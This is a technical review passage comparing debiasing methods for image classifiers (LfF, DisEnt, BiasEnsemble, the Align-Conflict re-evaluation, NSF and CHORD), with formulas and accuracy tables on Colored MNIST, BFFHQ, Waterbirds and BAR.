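with $W$ the relative difficulty score, computed from the CE losses of $C_b$ and $C_i$. The $\lambda$s in this and the next formula are fixed weights that set the balance between the terms.

Both classifiers receive both sets of features, so the two encoders could learn the same thing. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues block the gradients from $C_i$'s loss to $E_b$ and from $C_b$'s loss to $E_i$. GCE therefore trains the bias encoder, $E_b$, and the weighted CE trains the intrinsic encoder, $E_i$.

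That alone doesn't stop $C_i$ from using the colour information in $z_b$. The swapping is meant to. Within each batch, DisEnt shuffles the bias features among the images, which gives $z_{\text{swap}}=[z_i;\tilde z_b]$, where $\tilde z_b$ comes from some other image with label $\tilde y$. The second loss is

$$L_{\text{swap}}=W\,\mathrm{CE}(C_i(z_{\text{swap}}),y)+\lambda_{\text{swap}_b}\,\mathrm{GCE}(C_b(z_{\text{swap}}),\tilde y),$$

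and the total is $L_{\text{dis}}+\lambda_{\text{swap}}L_{\text{swap}}$. If a green 3 gets the bias features of a purple 8, the correct answer for $C_i$ is 3 and for $C_b$ it is 8. In effect the network has seen a purple 3, with a shape taken from the large and varied supply of green ones.

With ten equally common digits, about nine in ten swaps bring in features from a different digit. With BFFHQ's two classes, only about half would, if the classes are similar in size. The weight $W$ also comes from the original image, as the loss is written. A green 3 with a weight of 0.13 keeps that weight after the swap, even though it now serves as a bias-conflicting sample. Since each such sample has little weight, any benefit has to come from the number of them.

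Swapping starts only after 10,000 training steps, about 47 passes through Colored MNIST. Lee and colleagues argue that the features are still mixed before then, so a swap could bring in part of the 8's shape along with its colour and make the label misleading.

### How much the swapping helped

The percentages below are averages over three runs, on the unbiased test sets for the first two datasets and on bias-conflicting faces for BFFHQ.

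| Dataset | Bias-conflicting share | Plain | ReBias | LfF | DisEnt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 35.19 | 70.47 | 52.50 | 65.22 |
| Colored MNIST | 1% | 52.09 | 87.40 | 61.89 | 81.73 |
| Colored MNIST | 2% | 65.86 | 92.91 | 71.03 | 84.79 |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 82.17 | 96.96 | 80.57 | 89.66 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 23.08 | 22.27 | 28.57 | 29.95 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 1% | 25.82 | 25.72 | 33.07 | 36.49 |
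| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 2% | 30.06 | 31.66 | 39.91 | 41.78 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 39.42 | 43.43 | 50.27 | 51.13 |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 56.87 | 59.46 | 62.20 | 63.87 |

DisEnt beats LfF in every row, by 9 to 20 points on Colored MNIST but by less than 4 on the other datasets. Several of the smaller differences are no larger than the variation between runs. ReBias scores highest in every Colored MNIST row, where its architecture suits the bias, but scores lower than DisEnt on the other datasets.

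The choice of loss weights is a weak point. Lee and colleagues used different weights for each dataset, and on Corrupted CIFAR-10 they also changed the weights depending on the share of bias-conflicting examples. Someone who doesn't know the bias in their data wouldn't know that share either.

Lee and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time to find out which mattered. LfF was not part of that experiment, so its row comes from the main results.

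| Method | Colored MNIST, 1% | Corrupted CIFAR-10, 1% | BFFHQ, 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 52.09 | 25.82 | 56.87 |
| LfF | 61.89 | 33.07 | 62.20 |
| Two encoders, no swapping | 74.03 | 27.73 | 59.40 |
| Swapping from the start | 72.29 | 32.81 | 61.27 |
| Swapping after 10,000 steps | 81.73 | 36.49 | 63.87 |

Without swapping, DisEnt does worse than LfF on Corrupted CIFAR-10 and BFFHQ, so its small lead on those datasets depends on the swapped features. On Colored MNIST, DisEnt has more than half of its lead even without swapping, and that part must come from the two-encoder design or its settings. Delaying the swapping helps on all three datasets, but swapping from the start is worse than not swapping at all only on Colored MNIST.

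The encoders seem to separate the two attributes better on Colored MNIST than on BAR. On Colored MNIST, $C_b$ identified the colour of 98.07% of test images, and replacing an image's bias features with another's lowered the accuracy of $C_i$ only from 76.08% to 71.40%. On a version of BAR in which 5% of the training images were bias-conflicting, the same replacement lowered the accuracy of $C_i$ from 65.20% to 38.96%, so $C_i$ still relied heavily on the features it was meant not to use.

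The result on BFFHQ is stranger, because the answers of $C_b$ matched the person's gender only 49.00% of the time, no better than chance. Lee and colleagues concede that complete separation remains difficult, particularly for attributes as entangled as age and gender. But a bias encoder is supposed to find the easy shortcut, and it seems to have hardly found it on these faces.

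## Did a more strongly biased model help, and did the gains hold up?

LfF's biased model has much the same weakness on BFFHQ as DisEnt's bias encoder. In *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, a paper from Choo's group, Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) trained it on data with 1% bias-conflicting samples, then tested it only on bias-conflicting faces. It got 55.84% of them right. A model that relied only on gender would score zero, so LfF's biased model had learned a good deal about age. The paper's remedy, BiasEnsemble, cleans the biased model's training data.

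### How a few samples spoil the biased model

Lee and colleagues blame the bias-conflicting samples. BFFHQ has only 192 of them among 19,200 faces at this setting, but the biased model still learns from them because GCE only delays this. They also trained a version of LfF whose biased model learned from true bias labels. On both Colored MNIST and BFFHQ, that biased model learned less of the intrinsic attribute. The weights of conflicting and aligned images moved further apart, and the debiased model became more accurate.

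They also used known bias labels to remove bias-conflicting samples from the biased model's training data, and trained that model with plain cross-entropy (CE). The debiased model still trained on all the data. The table gives the debiased model's accuracy in percent. Dogs & Cats is a set of pet photographs with colour as the bias attribute.

| Conflicting samples left for the biased model | Colored MNIST | BFFHQ | Dogs & Cats |
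|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 58.48 | 62.10 | 53.10 |
| 60% | 73.87 | 73.96 | 71.00 |
| 20% | 81.58 | 79.36 | 79.22 |

Those gains of 17 to 26 points came from changing only the biased model's data. Memorisation probably explains part of them. If the biased model trains on a purple 3 for long enough, it can memorise the label, and then the image loses its weight. Leaving such images out of the biased model's training data prevents this.

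The bias-aligned samples have to be kept, though. When Lee and colleagues cut both the bias-aligned and the bias-conflicting samples to 20%, accuracy on Colored MNIST dropped from 81.58% to 63.21%.

### BiasEnsemble

Without bias labels, something has to guess which samples are conflicting. BiasEnsemble does it by vote:

1. Train five networks from different random starting points, each for 1,000 steps with GCE.
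2. Count a vote to keep an image from every network that gives its labelled class a probability of at least 0.99.
3. Keep the images with three or more votes.
4. Train the biased model on those images with plain CE, and compute LfF's weights for all images, including the removed ones.

Suppose the five networks assign probabilities of 0.999, 0.998, 0.996, 0.995 and 0.97 to a green 3. It gets four votes and stays. A purple 3 with probabilities of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.995 gets one vote and is removed.

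LfF uses GCE to train the biased model itself, while BiasEnsemble uses it only to train the five temporary filter networks. Replacing GCE with CE in the filter lowered accuracy on Dogs & Cats from 81.52% to 71.84%, about the same as LfF without any filter, and on BFFHQ from 75.08% to 70.90%. This bears on the suggestion from one of LfF's referees to stop the biased model early instead of using GCE, because the filter networks all stop early and still do better with GCE. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because a threshold of 0.99 may suit GCE, which pushes networks towards high confidence on easy images.

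Five networks help because each tends to pick up only some of the ways gender shows in a face. Lee and colleagues used heat maps to see which parts of the face each network relied on. One network's map covered 98% of the lips and 5% of the eyebrows, while another's covered 18% of the lips and 74% of the eyebrows. Results on Dogs & Cats varied by 6.63 points between runs with one network as the filter, and by 1.13 points with five.

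The table shows the results with 1% bias-conflicting samples, as percentages averaged over five runs. The test images are all bias-conflicting for every dataset except Colored MNIST.

| Dataset | Plain | LfF | LfF + BiasEnsemble | DisEnt | DisEnt + BiasEnsemble | Conflicting samples the filter missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.14 | 76.81 | 81.17 | 79.99 | 82.11 | 1.42 |
| BFFHQ | 60.96 | 69.24 | 75.08 | 66.00 | 73.48 | 24.37 |
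| Dogs & Cats | 48.06 | 71.72 | 81.52 | 65.74 | 80.74 | 9.50 |
| BAR | 70.55 | 70.16 | 73.36 | 70.33 | 73.29 | 51.42 |

BiasEnsemble improves both methods on all four datasets, using the same vote, threshold and number of filter steps for each. Some of the gain on Dogs & Cats may come from the 5,000 extra training steps the filter needs. Lee and colleagues gave LfF the same number of extra steps and say this brought no gain, but its score on Dogs & Cats rose from 71.72% to 75.06%. That increase is within the variation between runs, and BiasEnsemble still scores more than six points higher.

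The filter works poorly on BAR. This version of BAR has 14 bias-conflicting images among 1,775, and the filter lets about half of them through. With so few images, the filter networks see each one many times in 1,000 steps, which may be enough to memorise the bias-conflicting ones. The networks also start from weights pretrained on ImageNet, so they may recognise some of the actions early on.

The filter lowered the biased model's accuracy on the conflicting faces of BFFHQ from 55.84% to 37.96%, but a fully biased model would score near zero.

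### Showing the debiased model where to look

Park and colleagues build on BiasEnsemble and keep LfF's relative difficulty score. They argue that weighting can make the debiased model focus on certain images, but not on the parts of an image that matter. So they pair each training image with another from the same class, preferably a bias-conflicting one, and look for what the two have in common.

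Take a waterbird photographed over water and another on land. For each position in the first image's feature map, the method finds the most similar position in the second and scores the match with a number $c$ of at most 1. A wing has a good match, while the water has a poor one. The method then compares how much the two positions contributed to the network's answer:

$$r=\left(\frac{2E'}{E'+E}\right)^{\tau},$$

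where $E$ is the contribution in the first image, $E'$ the contribution in the second, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the difference counts. The features at that position are multiplied by $\max(c\,r,\,1)$.

If $\tau=1$ and the wing has $c=0.9$, $E=0.2$ and $E'=0.8$, then $r=1.6$ and the method multiplies the wing's features by $cr=1.44$. If the water has $c=0.3$, $E=0.9$ and $E'=0.1$, then $cr$ is only 0.06, so the method leaves its features unchanged. Two extra loss terms train the debiased model to move its features towards the strengthened version and to classify correctly from that version.

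The partners have to be mostly bias-conflicting, but the images that BiasEnsemble removes include too many aligned ones. On BFFHQ, the removed images include about 76% of the conflicting faces, but also ten aligned faces for each conflicting one. Park and colleagues start from images that most of the briefly trained networks misclassify, and drop any whose loss under the biased model later falls below its early value. The dropped faces were mostly aligned ones that look unusual, for example because of blur, deep shadow or odd make-up. The remaining set holds half of the conflicting faces, and slightly fewer aligned faces than conflicting ones.

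With 1% bias-conflicting samples, accuracy on BFFHQ rose from BiasEnsemble's 75.08% to 77.56%, and on BAR from 73.36% to 75.14%. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, it rose from 62.58% to 65.22%.

The guidance accounts for less of the gain than the paper's argument suggests. Accuracy on BFFHQ was still 76.92% without it, but fell to 74.84% without the loss term that trains the debiased model directly on the partner images. Removing that loss term also hurt more than removing the guidance on Waterbirds, but not on BAR. On two of the three datasets, finding good bias-conflicting images and training on them more seems to matter more than guiding the model to the right region.

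### The group tests its own methods again

Both papers report the best accuracy each run reached on the test set. Nobody could pick a model that way in practice, because it means checking every candidate against the answers. In *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), also from Choo's group, object that most debiasing papers don't report how the settings were chosen or how researchers decided when to stop training. They compared ordinary training and eight debiasing methods using the same selection rule, networks and data.

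Their rule is the *Align-Conflict score*. It uses a validation set split off at random from the training data, and takes the harmonic mean of the accuracy on aligned samples, $a$, and on conflicting samples, $c$:

$$\mathrm{AC}=\frac{2ac}{a+c}.$$

At the 0.5% setting, the BFFHQ validation set has 1,990 aligned faces and 10 conflicting ones. Suppose one model gets 1,980 of the aligned faces and 3 of the conflicting ones right, and another gets 1,791 and 7. The first has higher ordinary accuracy (99.2% versus 89.9%), but the second has a higher Align-Conflict score (78.8% versus 46.1%). The score is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on the two groups, so it stays low when either accuracy is low.

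Ten faces is very few to choose a model by. If the second model got one more right, its score would rise to 84.7%. Choosing by the Align-Conflict score instead of ordinary accuracy barely changed the nine methods' average on BFFHQ at 0.5% (74.25% against 74.35%), but raised it from 32.04% to 41.34% on Colored MNIST. The score also requires someone to label each validation image as aligned or conflicting, and LfF was meant to make such labels unnecessary. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this requirement as a limitation.

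The next table gives percentage accuracies on the full unbiased test sets. For every dataset except Colored MNIST, half of the test samples are bias-aligned and half are bias-conflicting.

| Dataset | Conflicting share | Plain | ReBias | LfF | DisEnt | BiasEnsemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 34.61 | 21.62 | 62.01 | 59.99 | 66.71 |
| Colored MNIST | 20% | 92.77 | 91.68 | 90.76 | 91.97 | 91.32 |
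| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 73.46 | 76.64 | 73.07 | 71.72 | 69.61 |
| BFFHQ | 1% | 78.05 | 80.98 | 73.37 | 76.10 | 78.98 |
| BFFHQ | 5% | 89.42 | 91.91 | 78.55 | 85.10 | 79.80 |
| BFFHQ | 20% | 95.47 | 96.43 | 83.59 | 91.04 | 89.60 |
| Waterbirds | 0.5% | 64.18 | 66.57 | 59.80 | 66.55 | 61.73 |
| Waterbirds | 20% | 79.23 | 79.30 | 72.94 | 77.22 | 77.95 |
| BAR | 1% | 81.36 | 81.89 | 82.11 | 82.82 | 82.46 |
| BAR | 20% | 95.05 | 93.59 | 95.61 | 95.61 | 95.05 |

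LfF still helps a lot on Colored MNIST when the bias is severe. On the faces, LfF, DisEnt and BiasEnsemble all do worse than ordinary training at both 0.5% and 20%. LfF's deficit at 0.5% is too small to be meaningful. It did better than ordinary training on the conflicting faces, by 52.52% to 48.78%, but worse on the aligned faces, which offset that lead.

At 20%, LfF did worse even on the conflicting faces, which it is meant to help with, scoring 81.36% against 92.92% for plain training. LfF's referees had asked what the method does to data with no bias, and this result comes closest to answering them. The data still has some bias at 20%, since the plain network was about five points less accurate on conflicting faces than on aligned ones. But the 3,600 conflicting faces were enough for the plain network to learn to classify them well without LfF.

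ReBias did best of the nine methods in every BFFHQ row, which is surprising for a method designed around texture and colour. Another of Lee and colleagues' experiments may help explain it. They ran LfF on BFFHQ at 1% with a small three-layer network as the biased model instead of the usual 18-layer ResNet. The debiased model's accuracy rose from 73.37% to 80.47%, higher than BiasEnsemble's 78.98%. The small network was less accurate on conflicting validation faces (57% against the ResNet's 74%) and nearly as accurate on aligned ones. A biased model that can't learn much, which is close to the idea behind ReBias, may therefore work as well as one trained on carefully filtered data, and it takes much less computation.

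### Why the papers disagree

The ranking of LfF and DisEnt varies between papers. These are their accuracies on Colored MNIST with 1% bias-conflicting samples, from three papers by the same group that construct the data in the same way.

| Paper | LfF | DisEnt |
|---|---|---|
| DisEnt, 2021 | 61.89 | 81.73 |
| BiasEnsemble, 2022 | 76.81 | 79.99 |
| Re-test, 2022 | 76.17 | 73.30 |

DisEnt's lead over LfF shrinks from 20 points to three, and then DisEnt falls three points behind. Most of the drop from 20 to three comes from higher LfF scores, which suggests that the DisEnt paper's LfF runs were poorly tuned or stopped at a bad moment.

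The BFFHQ figures are even harder to compare, because the test images differ as well. At 1%, LfF scores 69.24% in the BiasEnsemble paper, which tests only on conflicting faces, and 73.37% in the re-test, which adds an equal number of the much easier aligned ones. On conflicting faces alone, LfF scores 60.72% in the re-test. BiasEnsemble drops from 75.08% to 63.14%, and plain training from 60.96% to 57.26%. LfF's lead over plain training thus falls from about eight points to three and a half, and BiasEnsemble's lead over LfF from about six to two and a half.

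Choosing models without looking at the test set probably explains much of the drop. The re-test also held back a tenth of the BFFHQ training data for validation, including some of the scarce conflicting faces. It hurt ReBias further by using a fully connected network for Colored MNIST, because such a network has no receptive field to shrink. ReBias scored 31.01% in the 1% setting, down from 82.78% with convolutional layers in the BiasEnsemble paper.

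Park and colleagues took most of their comparison figures for BFFHQ and BAR from the BiasEnsemble paper and again reported the best test accuracy, so their lead over BiasEnsemble has not yet been tested under the stricter rule.

### Newer methods, with and without a biased model

Deliberately biased networks are still in use. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) first train one by giving more weight to the images that are easiest for it, much as GCE does. A second network then learns what the first one missed. The method uses both networks' losses to pick 10% of the training data, and an ordinary network trains only on that selection.

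They measure *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy for any combination of class and bias attribute. On Waterbirds, their method scored 91.91%, against 81.15% for ordinary training with balanced classes. On a coloured MNIST dataset with 0.5% bias-conflicting samples, it scored 83.37%, against 56.61%. They list LfF at 75.2% on Waterbirds, below ordinary training, and at 77.0% on coloured MNIST, well above it. The re-test showed the same pattern, though they copied LfF's figures from earlier papers instead of running it again.

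Fazla and Hashemi also prove, for a simplified two-class model, when a network learns the bias first. The condition is

$$\beta^{s}(2\alpha-1)>\beta^{c},$$

where $\beta^{s}$ and $\beta^{c}$ are the strengths of the bias feature and the intrinsic feature, and $\alpha$ is the share of aligned samples. With 1% bias-conflicting samples, the bias feature only has to be about 2% stronger than the intrinsic one. With 20%, it has to be 67% stronger. LfF depends on the bias coming first, so this may be part of the reason it did so badly on BFFHQ at 20%.

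Other researchers have dropped the biased network. Like LfF's referee, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Let Samples Speak* that an easy feature is not always the bias. Their method, NSF, starts from an ordinary trained network and looks for images whose features lie closer to the centre of another class than to that of their own. It treats these as likely bias-conflicting samples, learns a transformation that suppresses the difference, and retrains only the final classifier. NSF assumes that the bias is strong enough to push images towards the wrong class, and the researchers say it may not work for weaker biases.

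*Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, argues that errors and losses, which LfF also relies on, don't distinguish bias from wrong labels or ordinary difficulty. Its method, CHORD, uses several pretrained networks to flag suspicious images, then checks them using the features of the network it is correcting. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 72.60% with ordinary training, 91.12% with NSF and 93.11% with CHORD.

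Both methods also worked in a test that directly addresses the referee's objection. The researchers swapped the two attributes on CelebA, so that the network had to recognise gender instead of blond hair. On this task, NSF raised worst-group accuracy from 90.56% to 92.43%, and CHORD raised it from 87.22% to 96.03%. Neither paper tested LfF on the swapped task, so how much accuracy it would have lost there is unknown.
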